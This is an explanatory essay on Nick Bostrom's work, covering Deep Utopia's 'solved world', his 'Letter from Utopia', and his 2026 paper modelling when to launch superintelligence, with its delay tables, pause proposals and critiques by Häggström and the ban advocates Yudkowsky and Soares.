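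Bostrom published *Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World* in March 2024, and the title alone made it more plausible that he had turned away from AI risk. The blogger Scott Alexander began his review on Astral Codex Ten by saying that Bostrom had become famous for asking what happens if technology is really bad and was now asking what happens if it is really good. On his web page for the book, Bostrom (2024) introduces it by asking, "But what if things go right?" He asks readers to suppose that people have developed superintelligence safely and ethically and are using it well. He calls the result a "solved world" and asks what would still give people's lives a point.

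The problem goes beyond unemployment. In a review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In a "post-work" society, machines do all the jobs. Bostrom calls this "shallow redundancy" and thinks people could cope with it by developing a culture of leisure, with more time for art, sport, conversation and nature. In a "post-instrumental" society, people don't need to make an effort for any practical purpose, even in their private lives. Most of the book is about this "deep redundancy".

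For example, a person without a job still has a reason to go to the gym, since nobody else can get fit for them. But in a post-instrumental world, tiny robots could condition their body while they sleep, so they would no longer need to exercise. Studying would be just as unnecessary if an AI could put knowledge directly into their brain.

Bostrom's answer has several parts, which he described to Greenberg (2024) in *The path to utopia*, an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking. He begins with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly, and adds rich experiences such as the appreciation of beauty or truth. He then adds "artificial purpose", the kind people have when they play golf. Golfers could carry the ball to the hole, but they have made using a club part of the goal, and people in a solved world could also set themselves goals that rule out asking an AI for help.

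Some people will feel that a purpose they made up doesn't count. Bostrom thinks more natural purposes could survive where people care who does something. If a community wants to continue a tradition, for example, it can't send robots to perform the rituals. He also suspects that there are "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors, that we barely notice while we are busy with urgent problems.

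The reviewers were not fully convinced. Hammerton complained that Bostrom shows how pleasure might make up for a loss of meaning but does not explain how to weigh one against the other. Alexander found some of the solutions gimmicky, such as arranging to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, so that the friend has a real reason to climb it. He also doubted that sport would stay interesting once scientists could calculate exactly how much each athlete could lift. These objections to Bostrom's account of life after success would apply whether or not success was likely.

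### Why the book is not a forecast

*Deep Utopia* assumes that people solve the control problem, while the chapter on doom in *Superintelligence* assumes that they don't. Both can therefore be right, and neither gives the probability that people will solve it. Bostrom could believe that a solved world would almost certainly be wonderful and still give humanity only a 10% chance of reaching one.

Bostrom told Greenberg that three problems stand between us and a solved world: alignment, governance and the ethical treatment of digital minds. He said the book "just brackets all of that" because somebody should at some point ask what comes next, even though most of our time should go into "making sure we actually get there". He was "ultimately optimistic" that life in such a world could be very good, but said he wasn't trying to sell utopia and that some of its implications were disconcerting.

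The book does show that he thinks a good outcome is likely enough to be worth preparing for. He told Greenberg that its "secret purpose" was to give people in AI laboratories or governments something to read before they decide what kind of future they want. It would be odd to write over 500 pages for these readers if he were sure they would never get to make that decision. This is evidence against the most extreme picture of him, as someone certain of disaster, though he had never claimed to be.

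Greenberg also asked whether systems like ChatGPT had changed Bostrom's view of what he wrote in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom said the book had held up well "in broad brushstrokes" and that he hadn't changed his mind, though he could now see more of the details. He was a little surprised that the systems were so human-like and that a pep talk could make them perform better. Bostrom had an obvious interest in saying that his bestseller had held up, but he could easily have distanced himself from it here if he had wanted to.

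### An older letter from the future

*Deep Utopia* also has a precedent older than *Superintelligence* in "Letter from Utopia", Bostrom's 2008 call to action from an imagined future. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies had posted an early version dated 31 December 2005. The letter's narrator, a possible future self of the reader, asks present-day humans to defeat ageing, expand their minds and increase their well-being. To convey the bliss described in *Deep Utopia*, Alexander quoted a line that also appears in the letter, about tears of gratitude making rivers overflow.

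The letter is much more of a sales pitch than the book. Its narrator says that guilt in Utopia is the knowledge that "we could have created Utopia sooner", but also fears that the pursuit of Utopia will bring out the worst in people. The narrator warns that "fools will build fools' paradises" and compares careless seekers to moths that burn in the light they fly towards. Bostrom was already combining extravagant hopes with warnings more than eight years before the book that made him famous as a pessimist.

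At least one reader noticed this long before the UnHerd interview. In early 2016, the writer Calum Chace linked to the letter on his blog and said that people often described Bostrom as a doom-sayer, "which he categorically is not".

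## Does his 2026 paper argue for rushing to superintelligence?

*Superintelligence* gave little more than a page to the idea that people alive today have reason to want superintelligent AI soon. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops the idea with equations and tables, asking when it would be best to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people who already exist count. For many of the parameter settings he tries, the answer is within a few years, often after a brief pause at the last stage, even at a risk of extinction that most people would find horrifying. The paper does make a case for speed, but the case depends on that moral assumption, and Bostrom says that anyone deciding what is best overall would have to weigh other things too.

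### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Some writers have compared building AGI to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading because it implies that people would be safe if they didn't play. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless something changes. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, the patient would live many more years in better health. A sensible patient would also ask whether a better surgeon might soon be available.

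The analogy fits individuals better than humanity. Each person has a fatal condition, but humanity as a whole doesn't, because new people replace those who die. The comparison therefore works only if future generations don't count. The risks also differ, since an ordinary surgeon who fails loses one patient, who usually agreed to the operation, whereas a failed launch of superintelligence could kill everybody.

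### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom begins by comparing two options, launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes the average person would live another 40 years without it, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. He also assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, or about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, which he rounds to 1,400.

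Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives them 40. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If success would give people only 60 more years of life, perhaps because nobody found a way to stop ageing, the condition becomes (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 33%. It rises to 67% if those years are also twice as good as life is now.

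IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) put the 1,400-year figure in its headline but called the estimate theoretical. The paper assumes this number for a world in which medicine has succeeded. Bostrom considers it conservative because a superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections.

The 97% also assumes that a year of life in the distant future matters as much as next year. Bostrom later tries a 3% annual discount rate, so a year of life counts for less the further off it is. On his formulas, this alone lowers the threshold from 97% to about 44%, or to 72% if life after the launch is twice as good. Even these lower thresholds allow far more risk than the "small chance" of annihilation Levy describes in *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*.

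These thresholds are for the chance that everyone dies, not the chance that alignment fails. Bostrom thinks a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so he says the highest tolerable probability of misalignment could be even higher, "plausibly as high as 100%" on his assumptions.

### How long to wait

People could also launch superintelligence later, and researchers could use the time to make it safer. But more people would die before the launch.

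To simplify the trade-off, suppose that 2.5% of people die each year and that all that matters is a person's chance of being alive after the launch. If the risk from AI is 20% now and will be 15% next year, launching now gives people an 80% chance. Waiting a year gives them 0.975 × 0.85, or about 83%, so it is worth waiting. If the risk is 6% now and will be 5% next year, launching now gives them 94%, while waiting gives them 0.975 × 0.95, or about 93%, so waiting is a mistake even though it makes AI safer. If the risk is below 2.5%, a year's delay would not be worth it even if it made AI perfectly safe.

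Bostrom's own model also counts the years that people live before the launch. He assumes that safety work cuts the risk by a constant proportion each year, so at 10% a year a risk of 20% would fall to 18% and then to 16.2%. If p is the initial risk, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate of safety progress in continuous form, the best delay is

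t* = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or no delay at all if the result is negative. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong gives these delays, among others:

| Yearly cut in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
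| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

A higher initial risk makes the best delay longer. If safety progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes small and a long wait is unnecessary. If it is very slow, waiting often achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. The best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate or the initial risk is extreme.

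Discounting the future usually lengthens the best delay before launching superintelligence, because the centuries of life that people stand to gain are worth less. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, a 3% discount rate changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best again. Risk aversion favors waiting somewhat longer.

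The 2.5% annual death rate is a weak point. Bostrom gets it by dividing one by the 40 years that the average person has left, as though everyone had the same chance of dying in any year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, less than 0.8% of the world's population. In *Superintelligence* he used 1%, and noted that even this overstates most people's risk. At 0.8%, the second example above reverses, because waiting gives people a 94.2% chance of survival (0.992 × 0.95), slightly better than 94%. The model therefore overstates the risk of dying during a short delay by a factor of about three. This supports Bostrom's advice to readers of the LessWrong version against "fixating too much on all the specific numbers".

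### Fast at first, then slow

The basic model also treats a year of safety work as equally useful whenever it happens, which Bostrom doubts. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and have to guess which of their methods will still work. Once developers have a system ready to launch, researchers can test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months after that point, then fast progress for about another year, until the easy problems run out.

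A pause does the most good after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely. In this version of the model, the best pause often lasts a few months or a few years. If people can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, it is often best to speed up, because the most productive period for safety work then starts sooner. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He thinks the length of the pause should depend on evidence. In one version of his model, developers don't know how dangerous their system is, and they test it each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with an 80% risk of catastrophe fails a test 80% of the time. The best policy is to launch fairly soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They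 are also useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Events could also change how long it is best to wait. If AI that falls just short of AGI helps people make biological weapons, waiting becomes more dangerous. A treatment for ageing would make waiting less dangerous. Bostrom thinks that if people were confident that medicine would soon cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most of them could still expect to be alive at the end.

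### Who would do the pausing?

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra safety work. Such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it, and it ends when a competitor catches up. He is more worried about a government moratorium, which might last too long or push the work into the military. A strict international ban could avoid some of these problems, but he fears it might become permanent or lead to a global totalitarian system. He is more open to a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify compliance.

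He lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. The last item is the permanent ban he worried about in 2023. The list is rather one-sided, as the only possible side benefits of campaigning for a pause he mentions are more money for safety research and better general preparation.

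The pause Bostrom likes best also differs from the one his model favours. He says it is unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead is a few months. A company that gave up its whole lead might still pause for much less time than is best in many of his scenarios, and a longer pause would need the kind of coordination he distrusts.

### What the paper leaves out

Bostrom takes the person-affecting perspective throughout and excludes what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He had planned to include the impersonal perspective, which also counts future generations. In the note that opens the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left that perspective out to keep the paper from growing even longer, and that this work "might never get done".

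The omission matters because the impersonal perspective could reverse the conclusion. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that his 2003 article "Astronomical Waste" showed that even very long delays can in theory be best from that perspective, if they lower existential risk. Extinction would destroy the whole future, while a delay uses up only a little of it. For a civilisation that could flourish for a billion years, waiting a thousand years would use up a millionth of that time, so the wait would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about one in a million.

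Other dangers still limit how long people should wait, but the relevant danger is now human extinction, not individual deaths. If the initial AI risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay in Bostrom's basic model is eight months. With the same assumptions about AI, the same kind of calculation gives a best delay of about 29 years if the only downside of waiting is an assumed 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes. By then, the AI risk is just under 1%.

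Bostrom argues that a policy that gives priority to the worst off should move faster, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a gamble on superintelligence and less time to wait for better odds. He considers the objection that people have had a full life by about 70, in which case the old would gain little from a launch and the young could lose a lot. He replies that extra years seem less valuable after 70 mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence could cure or relieve.

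### Häggström's objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accused Bostrom of accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Häggström counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his views about AI. He had noticed hints of the new position in Bostrom's October 2025 interview with Jonas von Essen, but the paper still came as "a bit of a shock". As he reads it, Bostrom is no less worried about extinction and still considers it a substantial risk, but has concluded that the benefits are worth that risk.

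Häggström points out that launching at once is sometimes the best choice in the paper even if the chance of doom is 95%. In the basic model, this happens only if safety research makes no progress. If the risk falls by even 0.1% a year, the best choice is to wait 17 years.

Häggström's more serious complaint is about the restriction to existing people. He calls it "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom argue for speed and, if anyone objects, say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he leaves for a future that may never come.

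Bostrom is open about the restriction. "Existing People" is in the paper's subtitle, the abstract mentions the restriction, and he says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But he also opens the abstract with the surgery analogy, without saying there that it suits only one moral view, and ends the paper with a slogan that sounds like practical advice. On his website, he writes that it "becomes clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the LessWrong version has "becomes plausible". A careful reader will not be misled, but a busy politician might remember only the slogan. Häggström fears this, and says the thought of policymakers getting hold of the paper gives him nightmares.

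Häggström also doubts that people want what Bostrom's model assumes they want. He thinks that someone offered a chance to live to 1,000, in exchange for a 20% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030, would ask what the speaker had been smoking. He offers no survey, but the paper's treatment of risk gives him some support. Bostrom notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, and he adds a standard measure of risk aversion to his model. Someone with that degree of aversion would refuse the coin flip. But if the same degree of aversion applies to a choice between lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years, without discounting, that person would accept a risk of death of up to about 93% to get the longer one, and it is hard to believe that many people would.

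Häggström's last objection is about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence, though he doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. He calls Bostrom's silence on this "shockingly elitist". A defender of the paper could answer that a long delay also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to it. But that is a reason to ask those people too, and it doesn't give developers permission to decide for everyone. Bostrom's observation that the old and the young have conflicting interests makes the question of consent harder to avoid.

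### How he differs from supporters of a ban

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares want countries to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better AI algorithms. Bostrom responds to the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He notes that the treaty they propose would have no end date. Soares discussed the case for a ban with the podcaster Jim Rutt in *EP 327*. Their topics included the opacity of AI systems, which developers grow more than they design, and the idea that goodness is a narrow target.

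Bostrom disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares partly about facts. They regard doom as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon. In Bostrom's basic model, launching at once is never best if the initial risk is 99%. The best delay is about 16 years if the risk falls by 10% a year and 58 years if it falls by 0.1%, and if it doesn't fall at all, people should never launch. Someone who shared their estimate could therefore accept his moral assumption and still oppose building superintelligence for decades. Bostrom would still object to a ban that might never end.

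He has continued to recommend a late pause since publishing the paper. According to *#2525*, Shortform's summary of his July 2026 interview on The Joe Rogan Experience, he suggested that a brief, deliberate slowdown just before superintelligence could make it vastly safer. But he doubted that voluntary slowdowns were feasible, given competition between companies and between the United States and China. If he is right, developers will hurry towards AGI whatever he writes, and the hard part of his advice will be getting them to pause when they reach it.
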